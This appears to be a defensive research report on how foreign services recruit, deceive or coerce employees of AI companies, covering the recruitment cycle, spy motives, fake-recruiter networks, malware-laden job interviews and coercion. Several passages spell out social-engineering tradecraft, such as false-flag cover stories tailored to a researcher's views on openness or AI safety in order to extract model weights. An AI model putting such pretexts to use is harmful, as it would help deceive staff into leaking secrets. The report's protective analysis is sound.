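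Another of MITRE's answers is to build a separate catalogue. Strom and colleagues consider it valid to apply their method to subjects outside computer networks, as the AMITT catalogue does for misinformation campaigns, although the result is not an ATT&CK model. MITRE has since built a knowledge base of insider cases, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *2025 Impact Report* includes insider threat in the Center's research programme for 2026. A separate catalogue makes sense for analysts, who need different data to investigate a colleague than to trace an intruder, but a security chief who reads only ATT&CK would not find it.

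### What a coverage chart counts

The argument against leaving out most human routes is that some readers treat ATT&CK as a checklist. Many companies colour in a chart of its techniques to show which ones they can detect. Strom and colleagues warn against using the catalogue this way and call full coverage unrealistic. But they also recommend using it to compare the coverage of security products before buying one, which encourages people to count the techniques covered.

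ATT&CK counts can reach people who understand them less well than analysts do. After ATT&CK's April 2026 release, SCYTHE, a company that sells attack-simulation software, told its customers to update any board-level reports that cited tactic counts or coverage percentages, because the numbers had changed. Directors who read that their company covers 79 per cent of known attack techniques may well assume that the remaining 21 per cent is the whole gap. The figure would be the same whether or not the company had done anything about bribery or planted applicants.

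Adding the missing routes would barely change a company's coverage either. Suppose a company can detect 180 techniques. Enterprise ATT&CK had 222 in April 2026, so the company covered 81 per cent of them. Version 20 has 227, so its coverage falls to 79 per cent although its security has not changed. If MITRE added RAND's five human vectors as techniques and the company could detect none of them, its coverage would fall to 180 out of 232, or 78 per cent, a further drop of less than two percentage points.

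Every technique counts equally in the coverage percentage, so it cannot show that one uncovered route may be enough to lose the weights. This weakens the complaint against MITRE, since the figure is misleading mainly because of how it is calculated. A company could fix much of the problem by listing, beside the chart, the routes that ATT&CK leaves out and the name of the person responsible for each. For bribery or a planted applicant, that person may work in personnel or legal affairs and never see the chart.

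## How do employees come to work for a foreign service?

LAPSUS$ advertised publicly for employees and took whoever answered. An intelligence service more often picks a person first, then spends months or years cultivating them. CIA officers call this process the agent recruitment cycle. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, Burkett's 2013 article in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, divides the cycle into six steps: spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting, handling, and either ending the relationship or passing it to another officer.

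Burkett describes the recruitment cycle from the recruiter's side, and a case that ended in 2008 gives some idea of how it looked to the people recruited. Tai Shen Kuo, a naturalised US citizen from Taiwan who imported furniture in New Orleans, collected American defence information for a contact in the Chinese government. His two sources were James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer who later returned to the Defense Department, and Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst there. The account comes from Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017), a study for PERSEREC, the Defense Department's research centre on personnel security.

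### The six steps in one case

**Spotting** is the officer's search for someone who has access to the information or could lead him to a person who does. The target sees only a new acquaintance. Kuo met Fondren at a country club where both were members, and Bergersen at a party in Virginia. Neither meeting would have left evidence for an employer to find.

Next the officer assesses the target, checking whether they really have the access and what might persuade or deter them. Bergersen had a Top Secret clearance and worked on foreign arms sales. He was also thinking about leaving government and hoped for a well-paid consulting job. Questions about such things sound like friendly interest in the target's career, and the only trace they leave may be a colleague's memory of an inquisitive stranger.

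In the developing stage, the officer builds a friendship and tests whether the target responds to small requests. Kuo took Bergersen to restaurants and to Las Vegas, where Kuo paid for Bergersen's gambling. Kuo also asked Fondren for opinion papers on Asia, supposedly for an academic friend in Hong Kong, and paid $800 to $1,500 for each. Lisenbee's *Covert Connections*, a US Air Force article about approaches on LinkedIn, describes such paid reports as a first hook and notes that writing them is legal in many Western countries if they contain no secrets. Burkett gives the internal telephone directory as the classic first request for something that isn't public.

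This step leaves more traces than the first two, though mostly outside the workplace. Fondren travelled to China with Kuo, exchanged dozens of emails with the Chinese contact, and ran a consulting business that had only one client. Employers often don't learn of an approach even when it is made in writing. In MITRE's *Economic Espionage* experiment, researchers sent employees three increasingly direct messages, modelled on real ones from foreign adversaries, and no more than 39 per cent reported them.

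Before asking an employee to spy, an intelligence officer needs to know whether she will agree and, if she refuses, whether she will keep quiet. The Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime predecessor, taught its officers to let the target make the first concrete suggestions and to leave themselves a way out if the target refused. When requests escalate gradually, the target may not notice the point at which she decides to spy. Kuo asked Bergersen for public reports from his office, then for restricted ones, then for classified ones. A proposal made over dinner leaves no record unless one of the two talks about it.

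During handling, the officer has to judge whether the information is true, how much the agent is holding back and whether anyone suspects her. She receives instructions, usually some training in avoiding attention, and often a lot of reassurance. For the first time, her work for the service leaves regular traces at her employer, but she and the officer can keep them small if they are careful. When Fondren returned to government in 2001, he stopped emailing the Chinese contact and dealt only with Kuo. Bergersen once lent Kuo a classified report, and Kuo copied long passages by hand in a restaurant while Bergersen waited in the car.

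An officer may hand the agent to a successor, or end the relationship because the agent has lost access or begun to make mistakes. Burkett writes that agents burn out under the strain of a double life. The agent then meets a new officer or stops hearing from the service without explanation. In this case the FBI ended the relationship. While investigating Chi Mak, an engineer who had spied for China inside a US defence contractor for decades, investigators found the names of Kuo and his Chinese contact in Mak's address books. The lead to Bergersen and Fondren came from another spy's home, not from either man's office. Bergersen received 57 months in prison and Fondren 36.

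A volunteer skips the early steps but may still go through the later ones. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 intending to sell information once, for $50,000, but a Soviet officer persuaded him to continue, which he did for nine years. Employers can hope to notice a recruited employee during development, a phase that volunteers skip.

### Two accounts of why people agree

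The best-known account of motive is MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise and ego. Compromise means blackmail or other coercion, and in some versions the C stands for coercion. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces the acronym's first appearance in print to the memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. Charney thinks conventional wisdom did more than research to shape early American ideas about why people spy.

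People who use MICE sometimes classify the same spy differently. Burkett gives Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who worked for the CIA and British intelligence, as an example of ideology. Payne and Mienie (2023) use him to illustrate grievance, a fifth motive they add, because he believed that his superiors had unfairly denied him promotion. They put Robert Hanssen under ego, despite his claim that he spied only for money. If specialists disagree about a spy's motive even when they know how the case ended, a manager is unlikely to identify an employee's motive correctly in advance.

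Ames later said that the money mattered to him because it showed he was not a failure. Charney interviewed three Americans who had spied for money, including Hanssen, and concluded, in Herbig's summary, that the usual underlying motive was fear of failure.

Burkett objects to MICE mostly on practical grounds. He argues that officers trained in it learn to look for weaknesses and use them for control, for example by withholding payment, which can turn a committed agent into a resentful employee. He proposes an alternative, RASCLS, named for the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of influence.

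| Principle | How an officer can use it |
|---|---|
| Reciprocation | Do the target a small favour, such as advice on a visa, so that she feels she owes one |
| Authority | Appear to hold an important post, or to have the power to hire well-paid consultants |
| Scarcity | Tell her that the opportunity will soon pass |
| Commitment and consistency | Get her to agree to something small, then remind her of it when asking for more |
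| Liking | Find common interests and become the person who seems to understand her |
| Social proof | Mention other people who have done the same |

Cialdini describes a Boy Scout who offered him a five-dollar circus ticket and, when he hesitated, a one-dollar chocolate bar. He bought two bars, though he doesn't like chocolate, because the boy appeared to have made a concession. An officer could do the same with an engineer by asking for a model's weights, accepting her refusal, and then asking only how the company stores them.

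Burkett reinterprets the Ames case in these terms. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB officer at the embassy, told Ames, without threatening him, that the KGB's one concern was his safety. He asked how the KGB could protect Ames without knowing which of its own officers might inform on him. Ames then wrote down the names of nearly all the CIA's sources in the Soviet Union. In Burkett's reading, flattery and the offer of protection persuaded Ames to name them, which payment alone would not have done.

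Herbig's data give this account some support. She coded the motives of 67 Americans who began spying or related offences after 1989, allowing several motives per person. Money was a motive for 37 and loyalty to another country or cause for 30. But 22 were trying to some degree to please a relative, friend or handler, a motive MICE does not include. Hanssen, who did not fit the usual description of a needy person, wrote to his Russian handlers of "a long and lonely time". Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running* describes a CIA officer who prayed with a religious agent from a country that did not allow religion, and calls the prayers an integral part of their relationship.

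The evidence for RASCLS as a method is weaker. Cialdini's experiments concerned everyday requests, where agreeing has few consequences, and Burkett applies the principles to famous spies in hindsight. Most friendships involve favours and shared interests, so successful recruitments probably would too. Burkett does not compare how often officers succeed with each approach.

The two accounts are compatible, since MICE describes what the target already wants and RASCLS describes what the officer does, but they suggest different defences. A company that relies on MICE will look for employees with debts or grudges. If Burkett is right, an officer can also recruit people who have neither, so the company would do better to teach all staff to recognise a favour that leads to a request.

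### Why the adversary can hide who it is

RAND points out that an adversary can pose as anyone, which affects every step of the cycle. Many employees would refuse to help an undisguised foreign officer out of loyalty to their company, and any who reported him would expose his service. He can reduce both risks by using a false identity and a story that suits the employee's beliefs. RAND notes that people without experience of intelligence work tend to imagine instead an officer who has to pay, threaten or openly persuade an employee.

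A good cover story can greatly reduce a service's risk, because an approach exposes the service only if the employee refuses and reports it, and investigators then trace it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 per cent of employees refuse an honest proposal, half of those report it, and investigators trace half of the reports. The service is exposed in about 22 per cent of approaches. With a cover story, perhaps 60 per cent refuse, only a quarter of those report it because it sounded fairly innocent, and investigators trace a tenth of the reports because the name and organisation are false. Exposure falls to 1.5 per cent, so the service can approach many more people for the same overall risk.

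Kuo used this kind of false story, which intelligence officers call a false flag. He told Bergersen that the information was going to Taiwan, a US partner, when it was going to mainland China. Bergersen believed him but still knew that he was breaking the law, and said in an FBI recording that he would go to jail if anyone found out. Kuo told Fondren much the same story, but Herbig doubts that Fondren believed it, because Fondren had met the Chinese contact himself.

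RAND's two examples of beliefs an officer could use are that an organisation should be more transparent and that AI should advance more slowly. If a researcher wants more openness, the officer might pose as the organiser of a public archive of AI methods. She may already think scientists should publish their work, so a request for an unpublished technique would seem normal to her. But if she hands over weights for public release, she will expect to see them released. If they don't appear, she has reason to ask questions and the officer has to explain the delay, though this may not matter to him if he already has the files.

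If an employee wants AI development to slow down, the officer needs a more careful story, because giving the weights to another group would probably help somebody catch up. He would do better to pose as a campaigner who needs proof that the company neglected its safety tests. He could ask first for test results, then for details of who can use the model, and finally for a copy that "independent experts" could examine. Each request would seem to fit her aim if she believed the one before it.

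Herbig found that offenders often described what they did as help. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at a US Army arsenal who let an Israeli official photograph classified documents in his basement, told the judge he had thought he was helping Israel without harming the United States. A researcher who thinks she is helping the public could reason the same way. If her recruiter falsely claims to represent a campaign group or newspaper, she can check by calling its public number, and may learn that nobody there has heard of him.

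### How known spies began

The PERSEREC study gives the best public figures on how recruitment starts. Its database covers 209 American citizens who began spying or committed related offences between 1947 and 2015. The related offences include leaks to the press, breaches of export controls and theft of trade secrets. Most of the 209 were convicted, but the database also includes people who had defected, died or received immunity, if the evidence against them was clear. Several coders used a common codebook to classify the cases from press reports, books and other open sources.

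| How they began | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered | 34 (51%) | 47 (64%) | 39 (59%) | 120 (58%) |
| Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | 26 (39%) | 15 (20%) | 16 (24%) | 57 (28%) |
| Recruited by a friend or relative | 7 (10%) | 12 (16%) | 11 (17%) | 30 (14%) |
| Total with a known start | 67 | 74 | 66 | 207 |

The last column adds up Herbig's three periods. More than half of the offenders made the first move, and about a third of the recruits joined through someone they already knew. Warning AI staff about strangers at conferences would not address recruitment by friends and relatives, or volunteers. The line between volunteers and recruits is also less clear than it appears in the table. RUSI's *Poking the Bear* describes CIA videos that invite disillusioned Russians to make contact. A Russian who replied would count as a volunteer,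 although the CIA had made the first approach.

Coercion was rare. It was a motive for 11 of the 209, seven of whom began before 1980, and it was nobody's main motive from 1980 on. Herbig offers two reasons. Communist governments in Eastern Europe could no longer threaten the relatives of people in the West, and blackmail over homosexuality became less effective as attitudes changed. The first reason does not apply to an employee whose family lives under another government that uses such threats. Burkett adds that recruiters have reason to avoid coercion, because coerced agents are resentful and tend to do only enough to avoid punishment. CIA training discourages the method.

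The table has no row for people who joined an organisation to spy, because the study did not code them separately. The study also excludes foreign nationals, so Kuo's courier, a Chinese intelligence officer living legally in the United States, is not among the 209. Taylor and Snow (2010) similarly left foreign agents sent to penetrate security organisations out of their study of American spies, unless the agents had become US citizens and been caught. Planted staff are therefore missing partly because of how the studies defined their samples, and their absence is weak evidence of how many there are.

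The UK's protective security agency, formerly CPNI and now NPSA, has its own collection of cases. NPSA's leaflet for employers, *Personnel Security*, draws on the agency's Insider Data Collection Study to warn about employees who had no malicious intent when they joined but whose loyalties later changed. This group is broader than recruited spies. CPNI's *Insider Misuse of IT Systems* includes fraud and sabotage among the agency's cases of computer misuse, so an employee whose loyalties changed might simply have started stealing for herself. Some cases do involve recruitment, with attackers cultivating employees who could help them into a network. CPNI's *Insider Threat in a Pandemic* (2021) also told employers to watch for planted staff, meaning people deliberately trying to join.

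### What samples of caught people distort

These figures cover only people who were discovered, and they probably overstate the share of volunteers, who seem to run a higher risk of being caught than other spies. The most common way to volunteer was to contact a foreign embassy, and the FBI watches the embassies most likely to be interested. The figures also include people who were caught before they had passed on anything. In the 1980s, when many young servicemen tried to sell secrets, these made up 39 per cent of offenders.

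If volunteers were twice as likely to be caught as recruits, the 120 volunteers and 87 recruits in the database would come from a population in which only 41 per cent were volunteers. Nobody knows the real ratio. Recruits could even be more likely to be caught, since one traitor inside a service can expose its agents all at once, as Ames did at the CIA.

The study's end date also distorts the figures. The share of offenders who spied for five years or more fell from 37 per cent in the first period to 18 per cent in the last, which Herbig calls heartening for counterespionage. Part of the fall may be real, but anyone who started after 2010 could not have reached five years by the end of the study, and the most successful recent spies may still be spying. Motives are uncertain because the coders often had little evidence except what offenders said after their arrest, when a story about threats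 or good intentions might help in court.

The database's biggest gap for an AI company is that, like RAND's list of examples, it includes nobody who turned an officer down. It shows that foreign services recruited 57 Americans who were later exposed, but not whether they approached 100 people or 10,000 to get them. Most of the 209 worked for the government or the armed forces, where staff are regularly warned about such approaches and know that espionage can bring a long prison sentence. An engineer at a young AI company may never have had such a warning, and may have no reason to suspect espionage if a consultant asks her for a short paid report.

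## How are AI engineers approached through professional networks?

Kuo met his two sources at a country club and a party. An intelligence officer can now search LinkedIn, where people list their employers and skills, or post a job advert and wait for applicants. In June 2026 the FBI and the other security services of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned about such adverts in *Safeguarding Our Secrets*. The agencies attribute them to China's military intelligence services. Nearly all the published targets are officials, people with security clearances, or others who know about government, such as journalists. There is much less public evidence of approaches to AI engineers.

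### From a job advert to a request for secrets

The officer first needs a cover company, which usually claims to be a consultancy, think tank or personnel firm based outside China. Many claim to be in Singapore or Hong Kong. FDD (2025), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, suggests this is because a Chinese operation blends in more easily there and a target may be more willing to travel there than to mainland China.

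The company then advertises on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork. Government Executive's *Suspected Chinese operation aims to recruit former feds with job postings* (2025) reports that Foresight and Strategy, a firm that FDD's researchers suspect of belonging to a Chinese operation, offered more than $8,500 a month for a remote policy analyst. The Five Eyes agencies say that recruiters rank the résumés by how likely each applicant is to have sensitive access. An advert therefore lets recruiters do the spotting, and some of the assessing, in Burkett's recruitment cycle before anyone has talked to the target.

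Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who worked for Chinese intelligence, set up a fake company in 2018 and advertised jobs to people in the United States. NDTV's *Chinese Spies Using Fake Jobs On LinkedIn To Get US Government Information* reports that, according to the US Justice Department, 90 per cent of the résumés he received came from military and government employees with security clearances. The method was efficient because applicants told him where they worked and what they knew about, even if he never contacted them. Yeo later pleaded guilty to acting as an illegal foreign agent.

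Any interview takes place online. The recruiter hides his identity and may ask about the applicant's government contacts or, if she is in the armed forces, her unit and home base. Applicants expect questions about their work, so the recruiter's would seem ordinary.

The recruiter then asks for a trial report on a subject such as China's relations with another country. The applicant can often write it from public sources, much as Fondren did when Kuo first paid him for opinion papers. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) received an offer of this kind after it published an investigation into China's repression of dissidents abroad. ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists* reports that a man calling himself William Harrison, of a Singapore-based firm, offered $300 per article plus bonuses, without saying what the articles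 should be about.

The recruiter eventually moves the conversation to another messaging service, which he describes as more secure. The job site's operators can then no longer see what he asks for. When Harrison moved to WhatsApp, his contact details showed a Hong Kong number and a different, Chinese name.

Recruits receive between a few hundred and several thousand dollars per report, through services such as PayPal and Western Union or in cryptocurrency. The payment often comes from the account of somebody they have never met. The recruiter then says that the client needs more privileged information for further reports, and offers more money for it.

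This route can still lead to a meeting in person. The Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets* combines the bulletin with advice from the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), which warns that a recruiter may invite the target to a foreign country to meet "clients" who are intelligence officers. CSIS also says that recruiters may never reveal whom they work for, so that the target can plausibly deny knowing. This also makes it easier for the recruit to continue, because she can tell herself that she is a consultant with a demanding client.

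### What the FBI seized

On 10 June 2026, a week after the bulletin, US authorities seized 13 domains belonging to fake consulting companies. The Justice Department dates the scheme to November 2023. According to the affidavit behind the seizure warrants, the conspirators used invented identities, stolen identities and AI-generated photographs. They paid relatively large sums for research reports and pressed applicants for "insider" information. Contracts and confidentiality agreements made the companies look legitimate, and the confidentiality agreements might also discourage applicants from describing the work to colleagues who would recognise the scheme.

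The affidavit alleges a conspiracy to bribe current and former officials, steal identities and launder money internationally. Senior FBI officials blamed Chinese intelligence, while the alleged conspirators denied that any foreign government was involved. Kyabram Free Press' *FBI seizes websites tied to alleged China intelligence* reports that China's embassy in Washington called the allegation of a Chinese espionage threat "entirely fabricated". The Justice Department announced no arrests with the seizure, so no court has yet tested the claims against a defendant.

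The seizure probably did little to hinder the recruiters. Three weeks later Bill Hayton, a China specialist, asked publicly whether a Singapore-based advisory firm was a Chinese front. FDD's *Suspicious Firms Still Seek Professionals With Military and Government Experience* (2026) identifies three other websites with technical features similar to those of the firm's site. All four sites were registered between March and June 2026 and used Lovable, an AI tool for building websites. One gave phone numbers that regulators reserve for film and television, and the charity number of an unrelated London charity. FDD concedes that the evidence does not concretely tie the sites to Chinese intelligence. They could belong to ordinary fraudsters, although fraudsters would have less reason to seek out security analysts.

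Max Lesser, an FDD analyst, has found more than 100 other domains that resemble the seized sites, and many remained active months after he first reported them in November 2025. He told CNN that the 13 were "just the tip of the iceberg". He is also the source for much of the press coverage since early 2025, so these reports are less independent of one another than they may appear. The affidavit and the Five Eyes bulletin are stronger evidence because the agencies can draw on payment records and intelligence that an outside analyst cannot see, though they publish little of this material.

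### What MI5 counts as an approach

The largest published figures come from Britain. Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, said in 2021 that foreign spies had made over 10,000 "disguised approaches" on professional networking sites to people across the UK. The speech, MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021* (2021), does not state the period covered. ITPro's *MI5 chief warns public of growing cyber espionage threat* says it was five years, but calls the approaches "cyber espionage incidents", which makes them sound like thefts.

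The Independent's *MI5 boss says Chinese espionage in UK on 'epic' scale* reports McCallum's 2023 figure of 20,000 as the number of people in the UK whom Chinese spies had tried to contact online. The two figures do not show that approaches doubled in two years, because the earlier one counts approaches by any foreign service and the later one counts people Chinese spies had tried to reach. One person can receive several approaches, and a larger total may also reflect better detection.

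These counts can include messages that nobody answered, and they do not show how many people replied, wrote a report or passed on a secret. If one approach in a thousand produced a source, to take an invented rate, 20,000 approaches would produce 20. That would be a poor result for a recruiter who had to travel to each meeting, but a good one for somebody sending messages from a desk. The counts also miss approaches that nobody recognised. McCallum said in a 2022 speech that few of the people whom Chinese intelligence targets recognise themselves as targets (Hong Kong Free Press, *MI5, FBI chiefs warn over China in rare joint address*, 2022).

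Other governments give similar warnings with less precise numbers. German officials said in 2017 that Chinese operatives with fake LinkedIn profiles had targeted thousands of officials and politicians, according to FDD (2026), and in 2026 European security officials reported similar approaches to NATO and EU staff. MI5 warned British lawmakers in November 2025 about approaches "at scale" through headhunters and cover companies. City AM's *China threat policy questioned amid urgent MI5 warnings* reports that the offers included paid trips to China and cryptocurrency for information. The Chinese embassy in London called the allegations "pure fabrication", according to 1News' *MI5 warns UK MPs that Chinese spies are trying to reach them* (2025).

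Combining these counts with the PERSEREC figures on recruited Americans would not give a valid success rate, because the two cover different countries, periods and methods.

### Recruiters who send malware

North Korean groups also pose as recruiters, but to get malware onto software developers' computers. They send a developer an infected coding test to open, or invite her to an interview that requires her to install infected software. If she does this on a work laptop, the intruders can use the access her employer gave her. She has not agreed to help anybody and may never find out what happened.

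ATT&CK covers this kind of approach because the rest of the attack takes place on computers. Running the file falls under User Execution (T1204). MITRE also used that technique for the employees whom LAPSUS$ paid, but it fits a deceived applicant much better. A company can look for the malicious program and its outside connections, and can tell staff never to take an outside coding test on a work machine. These measures would not reveal an engineer who writes paid reports on her own computer at home.

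A target may not know at first which kind of recruiter has contacted her. ICIJ also heard from a "Gregory Thompson", whose firm supposedly operated from New York and wanted advice about repression of the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in China. He later sent a link to a document and asked for comments. The link resembled others that Chinese state-backed hackers had used to steal information from activists and Taiwanese officials. A reporter who opened it might have had her files stolen before anyone offered her money.

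Developers may be especially exposed to malware delivered through fake job interviews, because running unfamiliar code is a normal part of a technical interview. An engineer who is secretly looking for another job also has a reason not to tell her employer that something odd happened during an interview.

### The evidence for AI staff

In March 2025, Lesser described to Reuters a network of fake consulting and headhunting firms "targeting former government employees and AI researchers" (The Japan Times, 2025). This is the most direct public claim that fake headhunters have targeted AI staff. Reuters and Lesser found that some of the firms' websites overlapped or shared a server. These links support his claim that the firms were connected, but do not show who ran them or whether any researcher replied. In that remark, Lesser named no AI company and mentioned no request for information, so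 it is at most evidence of an attempt.

AI companies warn their staff about spies. An October 2026 Wall Street Journal article, republished by Mint, described OpenAI's security training, citing unnamed people familiar with it. In one scenario, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground, asks about their work and turns out to be a spy. Company leaders have also warned that outsiders might offer employees money, eavesdrop on them in cafés or try to seduce them. OpenAI tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office and to wipe whiteboards in case cleaners are working for someone else. Staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

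The Journal does not report that any of these training scenarios happened to an AI employee. They show what the companies fear, and those fears may come from real incidents the companies keep private or from security consultants' general advice. The Journal published the article after prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee over a hidden recording device, a case with no reported link to a recruiter. The scenarios mostly happen in person, whereas the Five Eyes bulletin concerns online job adverts, so staff trained only to distrust strangers in cafés would be poorly prepared for a polite offer of consulting work.

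Stronger claims have less support. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assumed in March 2025 that foreign services had already obtained sensitive information from AI companies, according to Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies*, but the article mentions no specific case. He was also asking the US government for help with security at the time. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, is 90 per cent certain that spies are already inside the big AI labs, according to NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley*. He may know something he cannot publish, but outsiders have little basis for judging his estimate without the reasons behind it.

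The official warnings therefore apply to AI engineers mainly by analogy. Foreign services already use this method, and they are interested in technology as well as policy. In 2021 McCallum told people in high-tech businesses and cutting-edge research that foreign spies would find them more interesting than they might think. CSIS includes the private and academic sectors among the targets of online recruitment, along with the friends and family of people in sensitive jobs. States have also recruited inside technology companies. In 2022 US prosecutors convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee who had given Saudi Arabia private data about the kingdom's critics for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

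The analogy is weaker in other respects. The known adverts ask for defence and foreign affairs analysts, so few engineers would answer them. A fee of $300 or even several thousand dollars may tempt an official who has just lost her job, but it would matter less to a well-paid engineer with several job offers. An intelligence service would have to offer something else, perhaps a senior advisory role or an invitation to speak. Much of the money and effort behind the published campaigns may also be irrelevant to AI, since the bulletin concerns military intelligence services that mainly want military, political and economic information.

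An engineer's paid report could easily reveal an unpublished training method, but not a model's weights. To get the weights, the recruiter would have to persuade her to copy files or give someone access, which is a much larger step than adding detail to a report. Approaching engineers online is therefore a more plausible way to steal AI research ideas than to steal weights directly, though an engineer's reports could still reveal which colleagues can access the weights and how the company stores them.

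### Easy to find, hard to check

Finding a suitable engineer takes little skill. Research papers list their authors and often their employers, so a reader can work out who specialises in a subject and who they work with. LinkedIn profiles add job titles and dates. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, calls the site "a targeter's perfect dream" because people use it to boast about their achievements. The Journal also reports that AI staff often change companies. This gives them good reason to keep their profiles current and answer recruiters, and they remember the methods of each company they have worked for.

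CSIS's published signs of a fake recruiter include an attractive profile photo, a common name, a generic consultancy, spelling mistakes, and a senior title that does not match a young face. Some of these signs are becoming less useful. AI tools write fluent English, and an image search is less likely to expose a newly generated photo than one copied from another site. Many genuine recruiters also have common names, work for small firms and choose flattering photos.

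Most steps of the approach also have an innocent counterpart.

| Step | Why it can look normal | What an engineer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected message | Headhunters contact strangers all day | Whether the firm's address, phone number and registration are its own |
| Unnamed client | Headhunters often protect a client's name | Whether the recruiter will identify the client before any work starts |
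| Paid trial report | Companies pay outside experts for advice | Whether her employer allows it |
| Move to WhatsApp or Telegram | Many people prefer to chat there | Whether the name and number still match |
| Payment | Small firms use online payment services | Whether the money comes from the firm or from a stranger |
| Request for details | Interviewers ask what applicants have worked on | Whether the answer is public |

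A request for non-public information is the clearest sign of espionage, but it tends to arrive after the engineer has taken money and come to like the arrangement. Even then, she may be unsure whether the answer is secret. A competitor's recruiter could ask the same question about her training methods, and she would be wrong to answer him too, so she can refuse without knowing whether the person asking is a spy.

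Checking the company is more useful early on. A search of a few minutes would have shown that the phone numbers and charity registration on the site FDD examined did not check out. But an engineer who wants to leave her job may not want to ask her own security team to check, since asking would reveal that she is looking for work. Holden Triplett, a former director of counterintelligence at the US National Security Council, has proposed that the government offer former employees background checks on companies before they accept work. An AI company could offer its current staff the same service through an outside firm that does not pass on their names.

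## How are employees coerced, and how are agents planted as applicants?

An engineer can ignore an odd consulting offer, but it is harder to refuse someone who threatens to hurt her, her relatives or her career unless she helps. There is little public evidence that staff at AI companies are coerced this way. Much more is known about applicants who already work for a foreign state, mainly because US prosecutors have spent years pursuing a North Korean scheme of this kind.

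### Four kinds of threat

Physical force needs the least preparation. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. RAND lists this under military takeover rather than extortion, presumably because the soldiers wanted control of the buildings and did not need employees' secret help. The case shows what a government can do to technical staff on its own territory, but it is a poor guide to covert threats. Everyone in the building knew about the soldiers, whereas an engineer threatened at home may tell no one.

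A state can also threaten relatives who live within its reach. RAND cites the wartime case of Russia and the families of Ukrainian officers, as well as reports that China intimidates and coerces exiles and others around the world on a scale no other state matches. The reports about China are decent evidence that a government will pressure people who live abroad, but RAND describes no case among them in which the victim was forced to steal from an employer.

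Officials can also coerce employees with ordinary legal powers. When Sidd Bikkannavar of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory returned from Chile, US border officers detained him and pressed him to let them search his NASA phone. The evidence is better than for the other kinds of threat because the person, the employer and the agency are all publicly known. But the officers worked for his own government, and RAND does not suggest that they wanted NASA's secrets. A foreign border officer could do the same to an AI engineer who travels with her work laptop. Her company can remove most of the danger by giving travellers devices that hold no credentials for its systems.

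In the fourth kind, the adversary creates the threat by drawing someone into a small wrong. The best recent evidence comes from the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), a public notice of 13 October. North Korean workers who hold remote jobs under false names pay Americans for favours, such as keeping a laptop running at home or appearing on camera in their place. They look for people who are short of money and unlikely to ask questions. According to the FBI, the workers have then used threats of violence and other intimidation to make Americans continue. Fakti.bg's *ФБР*, a Bulgarian summary of the notice, adds that they sent other US-based helpers to the homes of people who hosted laptops.

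The favour is a federal crime, so a helper who goes to the police has to admit to it. In 2026 US courts sentenced two hosts, Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, to 18 months in prison each. The FBI's notice is strong evidence that these threats occur, because the FBI has seen them in its own investigations, but it includes no victims' names and no count. The helpers were also not employees. But an engineer who had sold one internal document would be in much the same position, with more to lose.

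### What is known about AI staff

Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (March 2024) lists employees pressured into spying by their authoritarian home states as a threat to AI developers, but gives no example. John Carlin, a lawyer and former US Justice Department official, told Axios that some smaller companies he had advised "just haven't thought about it at all". His account is anecdotal, drawn from his own clients and audiences, and is more than two years old.

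The best-documented state pressure on AI researchers applies to people who work in China. In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not banned such visits. Some engineers at private firms already had to report their travel plans. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, in The Straits Times, cited unnamed people who said that by May 2026 certain founders, researchers and executives, including some at Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before going abroad. Officials choose them individually, based on how important they consider each person's work.

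In September the authorities extended the rule to some spouses and children. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that these relatives now need approval even for short trips, and that officials have notified several people. Both articles carry Bloomberg's reporting, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The industry ministry did not answer questions for either article.

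The evidence for a related measure is firmer because the government published it. AFP reported in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that on 15 September 2026 China brought in rules allowing exit bans on citizens it considers a danger to its industrial or technological security. Pandey (2026) reports in *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans* that the rules also cover people who break technology-export regulations, and that analysts worry about how broad the new rules are.

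These measures are meant to keep know-how in China, and nobody has reported that officials used them to make someone steal from a foreign company. But they do give officials something to offer or withhold. An engineer who left a Chinese AI firm for an American one might go home to see her parents and find that she cannot leave, and an official could then ask about her work. A company that responded by distrusting everyone with family in China would alienate the people who most need a safe way to report a threat.

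### Why few coerced spies come to light

Coercion was a motive for only 11 of the 209 Americans in Herbig's espionage data. Many cases could be missing, though, because coerced people may seldom be discovered. They may not come forward because they are afraid for someone or have already broken the law, and they don't attract attention by spending unexplained money or boasting to a friend.

If coerced spies were only a fifth as likely to be exposed as other spies, equal exposure would have revealed 55 cases instead of the 11 known, and coercion would have played a part in about 22 per cent of cases instead of 5. So even a large difference in detection would leave coercion in a minority of cases.

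The published share may also be too high. A defendant who says she acted under threat may get a lighter sentence, so some of the 11 may have exaggerated. Burkett observes that coerced agents tend to resent their handlers. An agent who wants to get out is more likely to confess than one who enjoys the work.

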